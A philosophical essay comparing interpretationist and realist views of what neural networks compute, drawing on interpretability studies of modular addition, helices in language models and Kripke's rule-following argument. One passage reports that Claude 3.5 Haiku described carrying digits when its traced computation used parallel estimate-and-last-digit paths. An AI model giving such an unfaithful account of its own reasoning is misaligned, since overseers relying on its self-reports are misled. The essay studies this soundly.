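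A pattern at this level is real if it compresses and predicts, and the Pizza does both in Model A, the network with constant attention that Zhong and colleagues studied. When they kept only one circle, the short Pizza formula described nearly all the variation in 205,379 logits. It also predicted which pairs of inputs the network would get wrong, which can't be predicted from the description "adds modulo 59".

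Knowing how a network works internally can also explain changes that no one would expect from its answers, such as the sudden improvement called grokking. But Nanda and colleagues measured hidden progress using the frequencies of the finished network, so they explained the improvement only after the fact.

The same standard applies to the later claim that the Clock does not arise. In Model B, the supposed Clock, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues described more than 73,000 preactivations almost completely with two numbers for each sum, and the points formed the Pizza's disc. So of the two patterns, only the Pizza's is real at that stage of the network. The same network's logits, however, look more like a Clock's. Dennett can accept both findings because he holds that the presence of one pattern does not rule out another.

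We can use his test to check whether a pattern is present in a given set of data, but not to decide which data determine what the system computes. The table of answers contains only addition, while the logits and preactivations contain other patterns as well.

### Strict and liberal interpretationism

Interpretationists can fill this gap in two ways. On a strict version of the view, only a system's answers count, so two systems that give the same answer to every possible input compute the same thing. On a liberal version, the best interpretation also has to fit how the system works internally.

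Davidson's restriction to behaviour suggests the strict version, although he was writing about speakers, not machines. Its verdict is clear, but it also applies to a table that stores all 12,769 answers. Ned Block based a well-known argument against behavioural tests on examples like this.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the clearest model for the liberal version. In his example, a certain hardware state of a Texas Instruments 58C pocket calculator counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state causes in calculators of this model. The state still stands for that number even in a defective calculator where it has different effects. An inner state therefore gets its interpretation from its usual causal role in the kind of system it belongs to.

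This is harder to apply to trained networks than to calculators. Each network starts from different random weights, so the neuron in a given position may have a different frequency and role in every run. A common interpretation would have to identify neurons by their waves instead of their positions. It is also unclear whether the relevant kind is all modular adders, all one-layer transformers or only those with constant attention. Lewis concedes that such questions may have no definite answer, and that the interpretation is indeterminate to that extent.

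Dennett's position in *True Believers* lies between the two versions. His criterion is purely behavioural, but he thinks that rich behaviour "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a believer. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so it hardly has beliefs about heat. If we add eyes, ears and knowledge of geography, and give it more ways to act, it could do fewer other jobs without internal changes. A modular adder is near the thermostat's end of this scale. Its behaviour is a single table of inputs and outputs, so Dennett's constraint is too weak to determine which procedure it uses.

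Dennett also separates the claim that behaviour shows a real pattern from the claim that a similar pattern in the brain produces it. He thought the first was beyond doubt for human beings and the second only plausible. Researchers could check the second claim in the small networks, where they found circles on which adding angles corresponds to adding numbers modulo p. But the Clock and the Pizza both use these circles, so finding an inner pattern that mirrors the behaviour may not show which procedure a network uses.

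The case challenges the strict version of interpretationism. Researchers disagreed about Model B, and measurements of its neurons supported one side better than the other, so there was something to be right or wrong about. A strict interpretationist can reply that the dispute was about *how* the network adds, not *what* it computes. This is consistent, but it reduces "what the network computes" to the input-output function, which everyone already agreed on.

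The liberal version can treat the dispute as one about computation, but its defenders must then explain how it differs from realism. For a realist, the causal organisation settles what the network computes even if nobody gains anything by describing it. For a liberal interpretationist, an inner difference counts only if an interpretation that includes it is better, for instance because it predicts more. Describing the network as an adder is enough for someone who only needs correct sums, but someone who plans to remove neurons needs to know about the circles. Realists who want *strong equivalence*, meaning the same procedure and not only the same answers, will not be satisfied with a standard that varies with the purpose.

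### Whether the observer decides

That variation leads to the most common objection to interpretationism, that it makes computation depend on the observer. Dennett answers that the "decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", but whether the stance would succeed is an objective fact. Nobody has to regard a network as an adder, but anyone who does will predict all 12,769 answers correctly, and this was true before anyone tried.

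The reply is harder to accept when two interpretations succeed equally well. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have different schemes for predicting the behaviour of a woman named Ella. Both schemes are usually right, but they fail on different occasions, and each man attributes his own failures to noise. They might even disagree about whether Ella will kill herself. Dennett thinks that both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact about which is correct. He also argues that two people may agree on everything a device will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines (idealised computers), because they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. In his view, the question of which machine it really is "has no answer".

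Davidson thought such cases were less dramatic and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Lewis resisted more firmly. He accepted that several compromises may be equally good when no interpretation fits perfectly. But if someone showed him two very different interpretations that both fitted all the principles perfectly, he would conclude that some principle was missing.

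A tie like the one over Ella can arise only where there are errors to disagree about. A network with perfect accuracy makes none, so "adds modulo 113" has no rival of this kind. Relabelling the numbers can still produce rivals of another kind, as can rules like Saul Kripke's "quus", which matches addition on every case considered so far.

The networks' internals leave more room for differing descriptions. McCracken and colleagues' simple-neuron model leaves out as noise the weak second frequency that Yip and colleagues used to explain a Pizza network's Clock-like logits. On Dennett's view both patterns can be real, since the first description is simpler and the second has fewer errors. The choice between them depends on whether one wants to predict the answers or the logits.

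### Reading AI systems from their behaviour or their insides

Philosophers who write about language models face the same choice between behavioural and internal evidence. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They note that very simple creatures could qualify on this view. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They think there is less behavioural evidence for language models than for people, but better access to the models' internal workings.

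*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that evidence from a model's internals is too fragile to take priority over evidence from its behavior. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects some property from a model's internal activity, such as whether a sentence is true. Even if the probe succeeds, the model might only be accepting the sentence for the task at hand without believing it. To tell the difference, Friedman and Duede recommend watching how the model behaves when the evidence or the stakes change. This is sensible advice for language models, which meet an endless variety of situations, but it cannot distinguish two modular adders, because researchers have already tried every input and the answers agree.

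Williams and colleagues favour combining evidence about behaviour with evidence about mechanism. Behaviour suggests and limits hypotheses about the mechanism, and a part's role is clear only once we know what it contributes to behaviour. Their view is also close to liberal interpretationism, because they would judge a division of a network into parts by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network, and they reject the idea that there is one true division.

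Chalmers adds what he calls *computational interpretation* to the options of Davidson and Lewis. The interpreter receives the algorithm a system is running, its computational states and the relevant facts about its environment, and has to work out the system's beliefs and goals. Chalmers thinks this is more realistic for AI than Lewis's task was for Karl, because we can have nearly full knowledge of the algorithmic facts. The small networks suggest a difficulty, because researchers had every weight and activation but still disagreed about the algorithm. An interpreter may therefore have to interpret the weights before there is an algorithm to start from.

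Chalmers also distinguishes two kinds of principle for deciding what an internal state represents. One is based on what the state carries information about, the other on how the system uses it, and interpretationist theories rely mainly on use. The two kinds can lead to different conclusions, as in Nanda and colleagues' main network. Its embedding includes a circle of frequency 31, which carries information about the input number, but the neurons don't use it.

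Goedecke warns in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* that a sophisticated enough probe could find almost any concept in a model, so he would trust a pattern only if changing it changes the model's behaviour. By that standard, the circle of frequency 31 is a real pattern in the embedding but plays no part in how the network adds, since removing a frequency hurt performance only if it was a key one.

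## The realist view of what the networks compute

Realists hold that the procedure a network uses does not depend on how people describe it. On their view, an interpretation is right only if it matches the causal relations among the system's parts. For example, Nanda and colleagues' main network does not use the circle of frequency 31 to add, and this would be true even if everyone described the network as using it.

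### Internal representations as causes

Jerry Fodor gave realism about the mind its best-known form. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that the only plausible psychological theories treat thinking as computation, and that computation requires internal representations to work on. According to Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987), to believe that there is milk in the fridge is to have an internal state that represents there being milk in the fridge and has the causal role of a belief. Thinking is a causal process that leads from some such states to others. On this view, a person who has no such state doesn't have the belief, even if attributing it to them predicts what they do.

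Dennett had objected that a chess program might be said to think it should get its queen out early, and that this might predict its moves well, even though nothing in its code states such a goal. Fodor replied that a system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it, but must explicitly represent whatever the rule applies to, such as the positions of the pieces. The small networks fit this division well. Their embeddings contain the coordinates of each input number, but no part of a network states a rule for adding angles or finding midpoints. The rule exists only in the way the weights turn some numbers into others. Fodor's realism can therefore treat the Clock and the Pizza as real procedures even though neither is written down in a network.

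Researchers can test whether an internal state affects a model's output by changing that state. Beckmann and Queloz describe such a test on Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained probes to read the contents of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. They then changed the model's record of a disc from black to white, and the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This change in moves shows that the model uses the record, whereas the probes alone could have picked up a by-product of the model's activity.

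### Same answers and same procedure

To describe how the two procedures differ, realists need a distinction that Zenon Pylyshyn drew in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure. Pylyshyn wanted cognitive science to aim for strong equivalence, because a program can give the same answers as a person doing arithmetic without explaining how the person does it. All the networks with perfect accuracy are weakly equivalent. In Pylyshyn's terms, Zhong and colleagues claimed that Model A and Model B are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

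A procedure consists of steps, so comparing two procedures requires a fixed list of basic operations, which Pylyshyn called the *functional architecture*. Multiplication is a basic operation on a machine that multiplies in a single step, but a machine that can only add needs a procedure for it. Similarly, learned attention in a transformer can multiply two quantities that depend on the inputs, but a network with constant attention has only weighted sums and ReLU. Anyone who says that Models A and B are strongly equivalent has to describe their steps in operations that both can perform.

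Pylyshyn looked to timing for evidence of strong equivalence. If people take longer over certain problems, a program that works as they do should need more steps for the same problems. Timing can't provide this evidence for the small networks, because a transformer carries out the same operations for every pair of inputs, but the logits can partly take its place. In Model A, the correct answer's logit is lower when the two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, so some sums are harder for the network even though it gets all of them right.

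Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that even perfect behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length. It would pass any test of that length, but because it only looks up replies, Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Nobody could build this machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, but the equivalent for modular addition is easy to build because the complete table has only 12,769 entries. A realist can say that the table and the trained network give the same answers but only the network calculates them. Block's argument does not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, though, because it rules out looking up answers without requiring that all intelligent systems work alike.

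Gualtiero Piccinini gives a realist account of computation that does not start from minds. In *Physical Computation* (2015), he argues that a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs and internal states into outputs by a rule that does not depend on what the system is made of. A trained network counts as computing because it can follow the same rule on different chips, whereas digestion does not count because it consists of particular chemical changes. Requiring a mechanism with a function is also meant to keep the account from treating every rock as a computer.

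Piccinini does not require that the states represent anything, so we can say that a network averages two pairs of coordinates without first deciding whether its embedding represents the number 55. But a correct account has to identify the system's actual parts and what each one does. This makes the dispute over Model B a factual one. If its neurons receive the Pizza's disc, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found for one frequency, then Zhong and colleagues attributed a function to attention that it does not perform there. Their description would be wrong about the mechanism even if the Clock formula fitted the logits perfectly.

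### Differences that appear only under ablation

Two networks that answer every sum alike can react differently to the same damage. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, Model A failed on nearly opposite numbers, while Model B had no such weak spot. The answers of the intact networks gave no hint of this. For realists, the argument is short:

1. The intact networks give the same answer to every possible input.
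2. The same intervention has different effects on them.
3. This can happen only if the networks already differed in some way that matters to how they work.
4. The difference was not in their answers, so it was inside them.

The internal difference therefore affects what happens and is more than a difference in how we describe the networks. The same reasoning applies to a single network before and after grokking, since it gives the same answers to its training sums at both stages but depends on the key frequencies only after grokking.

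The argument is sound, but it proves less than realists need. Two of Nanda and colleagues' networks with different key frequencies would also react differently to the same ablation, since removing frequency 14 hurts only a network that uses it, yet nobody concludes that these networks run different algorithms. Realists have to explain why failing on nearly opposite numbers shows a difference in procedure when depending on frequency 14 does not. They can answer that the failure follows from the form of the Pizza, because a network that averages points loses its signal for nearly opposite numbers whatever frequency it uses.

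Even so, an ablation can show that two networks differ without showing where. If the first layers of Models A and B both form discs, the models may react differently because of later weights or the weak multiplication that learned attention performs, rather than because of a complete Clock.

A similar argument applies to whether to trust language models in practice. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults a model about an unusual case. A score of 95% on past cases does not settle whether to trust the model, because another model could reach the same score with shortcuts that fail on this patient. Considering only similar past cases does not solve the problem, because which cases are relevantly similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what the doctor is asking the model. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that only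 something that persists inside the model from one case to the next can justify trusting it on a new one.

This argument has little force for an intact modular adder, because testing it on every possible input leaves no new cases. The argument matters when someone plans to alter the network or has tested it on only part of the addition table.

### The Fourier circuit as principled understanding

In their earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz use the internal organisation of networks to argue that some of them understand things. They distinguish three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding when it has one internal feature for something that people describe in many ways, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features into facts. It has *principled understanding* when it replaces a collection of facts with a compact circuit that generates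 them all.

Beckmann and Queloz use modular addition as their main example of principled understanding. They take the circuit to be the one Nanda and colleagues described, and compare it with philosophers' conditions for understanding. The circuit relies on true trigonometric identities, brings many facts under one principle, takes less storage than a list, and gives correct answers to new sums. It is also widely applicable, and weight decay favours simplicity. They call this understanding "crystallized" because the circuit stays fixed after training. The circuit does not enable the network to discover a new principle when given an unfamiliar kind of problem.

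This argument is realist because a lookup table that gave the same answers would not count. But the argument skips the multiplication, the step that caused the most trouble for the Clock account. Beckmann and Queloz write that the model can encode the angle-sum rules "directly into the weights" of its neuron layer, but weights alone cannot do the multiplication those rules require.

Their conclusion probably survives this correction. A Pizza also replaces thousands of sums with a compact procedure that handles new ones, although its rule for doubling an angle is only approximately true when few neurons carry it out. But if the conclusion holds for either procedure, then principled understanding separates a general procedure from memorisation, much as Block's argument does, and does not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

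### Helices in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a Clock in three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without a modulus. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

The researchers found that the models represent a number by both its position on a line and its positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so this circle records the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, and the researchers call the arrangement a *helix*.

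To find out whether the models use the helix, they applied *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt to another. For example, one could run a model on 20 + 30 and replace its state at the first number with the state it would have for 45. If the state matters, the logit for 75 should rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the state with their helix formula for the other number and averaged the effect over 100 pairs of prompts. At the most effective layer of GPT-J, the results were:

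| What they copied | Rise in the logit of the other sum's answer |
|---|---|
| The complete state | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The nine directions in which the state varies most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in the number | 3.09 |

The nine-component helix did better than a general-purpose summary of the same size. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, it had no useful effect. These results are good evidence that GPT-J relies on these waves when it adds.

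The researchers then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices of the two inputs to the end of the prompt. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and the neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. When the researchers kept about 1% of the neurons intact and replaced the activity of all the others with its average, the model answered 80% of the prompts correctly.

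Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock, because they all build a helix for the sum. But a Pizza also ends with the cosine and sine of the combined angle, so this result fits both procedures. The researchers acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that creates the new helix, and conjecture that it uses the angle-sum identities. Their data are also consistent with a Pizza, since the neurons that build the helix respond mainly to waves in one input and waves in the other, as a Pizza's simple neurons do. The evidence was weaker for Llama than for the other models.

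The helix helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The researchers found that the model's final logits rise and fall mostly with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The logits also tend to slope downwards, which favours the lower one. The researchers tested whether the model was failing to carry a digit and rejected that explanation, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

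### One adding mechanism for months, days and hours

The two-step procedure in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds in base 10 and then converts the sum to a month, day or hour, is a clearer case for realists. To find the month six months after August, this procedure adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Llama represents the months on a circle, so one might expect it to move half a turn round that circle instead, which would give the same answer.

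To find out which one the model uses, *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested it on 288 questions about months, 98 about weekdays, 1,152 about hours and 10,000 ordinary sums. For each task, a trained search procedure looked for a small part of the model's internal state that could be copied between prompts with a predictable effect. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer February. At layer 18, copying produced the predicted month about as often as the model normally gets these questions right. For weekdays and hours, it succeeded at least 40% of the time.

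The researchers learned more by copying in the other direction, from month questions into addition prompts. When they copied from a question about six months after August, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, it gave either the expected sum or that sum plus 100 in more than 60% of cases, and the copying never made it answer with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they led to different numbers. If the model had worked on a circle of 12 months, both questions would have led to the same point on the circle. The researchers also searched for such a circle where the model produces its answer, but could not reliably find one before layers 22 to 25.

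All the tasks rely on the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. The next table shows the model's accuracy after the researchers set some of that layer's neurons to zero. For the three cyclic tasks, it includes only questions that add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only those 28 in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
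| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

Accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons, so the model must have another way of finding answers. But these neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution. Nobody could have inferred from the model's correct answers about weekdays and hours that removing one small group of neurons would reduce accuracy on both.

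The model's mistakes are the best example of a fact that can't be learned from its answers alone. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, but only 55% of those that went past December. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed at adding or at converting the sum to a month. The researchers copied the model's internal state from the month questions it got wrong into addition prompts. The model then gave the correct sum in 63% of these interventions, which indicates that it had often added correctly and failed at the conversion.

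The explanation is incomplete. The researchers did not work out how the model converts a sum into a month. They could steer its answers by changing the waves directly, but only by making them ten times stronger than normal, and for some prompts this mostly failed.

Unlike the neurons in the small networks, each of Llama's neurons forms two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other sum. On the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. Such a neuron directly multiplies a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other, which is what the Clock requires. The researchers do not claim that the neurons carry out the angle-sum identities, and on ordinary addition none of the neurons divides the inputs this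 way. Still, a language model with multiplying neurons might learn a full Clock even if no small transformer does.

### Parallel paths and a mistaken explanation

Anthropic promotes research of this kind as a way to check whether a model deserves trust. In 2025 its researchers traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation with units that are easier to interpret. They then calculated how much each active unit contributes to later ones and drew the main contributions as a graph from prompt to answer. The graph is an approximation, and whatever the second network fails to reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret.

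The graph for 36 + 59 contains parallel paths. One uses stored associations to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the answer's last digit, 5. Both paths are needed to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method works, but the graph shows a different one. Someone who saw only the answer and the explanation would conclude that Claude carries digits, and all their evidence would support this. For realists, the example shows that an interpretation can fit both a system's behavior and its own explanation of that behavior and still be false.

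Queloz and Beckmann reject the assumption that a system's understanding of a subject must have a single location that supports everything the system can do with it. They call language models *polyphonic* because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output and nothing directs them. A model may need several paths together, as in computing 36 + 59. In other cases, it has several circuits that could each do the whole task. In one experiment they report, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task, with a penalty for reusing connections, and found several circuits that hardly overlapped.

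On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from *sound circuitry*, a set of parts whose states correspond to the structure of the problem and which use that correspondence to solve it. A model that contains such circuitry understands the case only if the case activates the circuitry, the model applies it correctly, and its contribution outweighs those of less reliable mechanisms. Failure therefore does not prove that understanding is absent. Earlier researchers saw the mistakes of a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes and concluded that it lacked a proper street map. Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its internal activity and traced the mistakes to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position.

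Llama's errors with months fit this account better than they fit Queloz and Beckmann's description of the model as having a "truly general and reliable algorithm". The adding mechanism is general, but on questions that run past December, the model often computes the correct sum and still gives the wrong month. In their terms, the sound circuitry is present and active but does not control the answer.

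Polyphony supports realism in one respect, since it makes understanding a matter of internal organisation. But it complicates the realist's question of which procedure a network uses, because there may be more than one. Queloz and Beckmann warn that when a known circuit is inactive, another sound circuit may still be at work. By the same reasoning, a network that shows evidence of a Pizza may also contain a Clock, and Zhong and colleagues suspected that some of their networks were such hybrids. A realist can accept this and list the procedures, with how much each contributes to the answer.

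### The interpretationist reply

An interpretationist can accept all of these results and deny that they favour realism. When researchers remove a circle or copy an internal state, they judge the effect by the network's answers, so their discoveries are predictions of further behaviour under unusual conditions. By Dennett's test, "averages the two points" is a good interpretation of Model A because it predicts the damaged network's answers, and nothing more is needed to make it true.

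Ordinary behaviour can also give evidence of the procedure. Llama has trouble with questions that run past December, which suggests that it does not simply move round a circle, since a circle has no last month. Williams and colleagues recommend searching for such behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms by mapping unexpected behaviour in edge cases and patterns of breakdown. The method could also help test Claude's mistaken explanation. A system that combines a rough estimate with a last digit should make different errors from one that carries digits, so an interpreter with enough wrong answers might be able to reject the explanation without examining the model's internals.

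This reply is strong for language models, which make many mistakes to study, but weaker for the small networks, which make none. An interpretationist could count the logits as behaviour, and Model A's logits do have the Pizza pattern even when the network is undamaged. But Model B's logits resembled a Clock's, and researchers drew a conclusion from them about its attention layer that its neurons did not support.

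Realists can also object to counting a network's answers after an ablation as more of its behaviour. We do not normally decide what someone believes by asking what they would do after brain surgery. Removing a circle changes the network's embeddings, so the answers that follow come from an altered network. They are evidence about the original only if the untouched parts still work as they did before, which is an assumption about internal causes.

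An interpretationist could widen the notion of behaviour to include how every part of the network would respond to every change. Both sides would then rely on the same evidence, and they would differ only over the liberal interpretationist's extra condition that a true description must be part of the best interpretation.

### If the Clock and the Pizza are one procedure

If the 2025 papers are right, the two transformers of Zhong and colleagues, which looked like an ideal example for realists, are no longer a clear case of weak equivalence without strong equivalence.

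The distinction between weak and strong equivalence does not depend on these examples. A table of stored answers is weakly equivalent to a trained adder because it gives the same answers, but not strongly equivalent because it uses a different method. Llama adds first and converts afterwards, which differs from moving round a circle of months even when both methods give the right answer. Small networks that receive the two embeddings joined end to end form a torus in their first layer instead of a disc, so they may be a better example than Model B.

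Disagreement about how to count algorithms is harder for realists. McCracken and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as one abstract algorithm while accepting that the circuits differ in detail. Another researcher could accept the same measurements and count two algorithms. If causal organisation alone determined the number of algorithms, people who agreed about every weight and every ablation should also be able to agree on that number. Pylyshyn would specify the basic operations first and then compare the steps, but nobody has established which operations are basic for a trained transformer.

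## What identical answers leave undecided

Interpretationists and realists both assume that the trained networks behave identically. Whether this is true depends on what counts as behaviour. Even where it is true, identical answers may not determine which function the networks compute, because each answer is a token that people have assigned a number.

### Answers, logits and responses to damage

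One can describe a network's behaviour at three levels of detail. The least detailed description includes only the network's answers. A more detailed one includes all its logits, and the most detailed also includes how the answers and logits change when someone adds noise to the network or damages it.

The idealised formulas for the Clock and the Pizza give the same answers but usually assign different scores to the candidates. For example, Zhong and colleagues found the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 in Model A, where p = 59. If the three frequencies have equal weight, each frequency k contributes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59) to the Clock's score for a candidate c. The Pizza multiplies each contribution by |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|.

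Both 15 + 15 and 20 + 10 equal 30. In the Clock, the candidate 30 scores 1 at each of the three frequencies, so its total is 3 for both sums. The Pizza also gives it 3 for 15 + 15, because the inputs are equal and every extra factor is 1. But for 20 + 10, the extra factors are 0.93 at frequency 17, 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, so the total is only 1.09.

| Sum | Formula | Score of 30 | Best wrong score | Lead |
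|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 + 15 | Clock | 3.00 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| 15 + 15 | Pizza | 3.00 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| 20 + 10 | Clock | 3.00 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| 20 + 10 | Pizza | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.16 |

Both formulas give 30 each time, and they agree on all 3,481 sums. The correct answer always scores highest because each cosine peaks there and, since 59 is odd, the Pizza's extra factors are never exactly zero. But for 20 + 10, the Pizza's margin over the next-highest answer is about a seventh of the Clock's. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 10 and 50 for the Clock, and 23 and 37 for the Pizza.

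Adding the same amount to all 59 logits changes neither the answer nor the probabilities the network assigns. Multiplying them all by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the answer. Neither operation, applied in the same way to every sum, could turn the Pizza's logits into the Clock's, because the Pizza's lead varies from sum to sum in a way the Clock's does not.

This difference can even affect the answers if we pick them at random according to the network's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. Language models often choose their next word this way. If we multiplied all the scores by 20 and picked answers like this, the Clock would get 20 + 10 wrong less than once in a hundred million tries, while the Pizza would get it wrong about 19% of the time.

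Removing the circle of frequency 17 also affects the formulas differently. Both still answer 20 + 10 correctly, but the Clock's lead falls to 0.14 and the Pizza's to 0.02, small enough that slight noise could change the Pizza's answer.

These formulas therefore behave identically only if "behaviour" means the answers they give. This helps interpretationists, since they can tell the two adders apart by their logits, without looking at their neurons. They still need a reason to count logits as behaviour. One good reason is that training adjusts the weights using a loss that depends on the logits, not just on whether the answers are right.

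Realists can reply that the unequal leads have internal causes, but they can no longer use these two formulas as an example of a difference that doesn't show in behaviour at any level of detail. Two networks with the same logits but different internal steps would be a better example, and the Pizza network whose logits looked like a Clock's comes close to providing one.

### Kripke's "quus" and a finite table

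Saul Kripke developed the best-known argument that a record of answers does not fix a function in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has never dealt with numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits their past use of the word is 5.

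Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild", but asks which fact about the person makes it false. Their past answers fit both functions. If they appeal to a general rule they once learned, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule in the same way. Their dispositions, meaning the answers they would give if asked, don't cover every sum either, because some numbers are too large for anyone to add. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and we can't call an answer a mistake without already knowing which function the person meant.

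Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models, treating the training data as past use. In their addition experiments, models were almost always right on numbers of the lengths included in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers reviewed six ways of helping models extend the rule. Many raised accuracy on longer numbers, but none eliminated the collapse.

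The collapse is evidence that those models did not learn a rule that works for numbers of every length. Kripke's problem would remain even if a model had passed every test so far, because there are always longer sums that nobody has tried.

This part of the problem does not arise for modular addition, because every input can be tested, leaving no larger numbers on which the network could be computing quaddition instead. With p = 113, any rival function must differ from addition on at least one of the 12,769 input pairs, so testing every pair will rule it out.

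### Which answers count as mistakes

Kripke also used the argument against the idea that a machine's physical make-up determines which program it runs. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs this version from a 1984 lecture by Kripke. Burgess's rival function is "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero above it. A pocket calculator will wear out before anyone can test it beyond that limit, so we may ask what makes it a multiplier and not a "nultiplier".

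Kripke argues that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what it is supposed to do, not just on its physical properties. The same output can be a fault in a multiplier but correct for a nultiplier. This is his main objection to the reply that the calculator would multiply correctly if it never malfunctioned. For ordinary computers, the designers' intentions settle which program the machine should run, but nothing comparable would settle it for an object that "just fell from the sky".

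In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) presents Kripke's problem as one about functions with infinitely many inputs, and argues that a minor extension of the standard account of physical computation solves it. Modular addition has finitely many inputs, so it doesn't need that extension. But the question of malfunction remains even after a complete test. Suppose a network answers every input correctly today, but a chip fault tomorrow makes it answer 14 to 55 + 71. That answer is a mistake if the network's function is addition, but correct if its function matches addition today and changes tomorrow. Testing the network today can't show which function it has, because both functions give the same answers today.

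By the standard set in training, 14 is wrong. Nobody designed the individual weights, but researchers chose the correct answers, and the loss penalised every departure from them. This standard comes from the network's history, so it would not apply to an identical set of weights that arose by chance.

### Renaming the numbers

A complete table of answers also leaves open what the tokens stand for. Take addition modulo 6 and replace each number n with the remainder of 3ⁿ on division by 7:

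| Old name | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Under the new names, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 2 × 6 = 5, which is true modulo 7 because 12 leaves a remainder of 5. The same happens with all 36 sums, because multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents. The exponents start again after six steps because 3⁶ leaves a remainder of 1. So a device that always gives the right token is a perfect adder modulo 6 under the old names and a perfect multiplier modulo 7 under the new ones.

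Unlike quus, this alternative predicts the same token for every input, so no further test could count against it. It also applies to the networks with p = 113. If we read each token n as 4ⁿ mod 227, a network that adds modulo 113 is multiplying modulo 227. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 16 × 64 ≡ 116 (mod 227).

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, give the same example for ordinary arithmetic. If we read every number x as 2ˣ, an adder that turns 2 and 3 into 5 is a multiplier that turns 4 and 8 into 32. People used this for centuries in the slide rule, which adds two lengths on sliding scales marked so that the total length shows the product.

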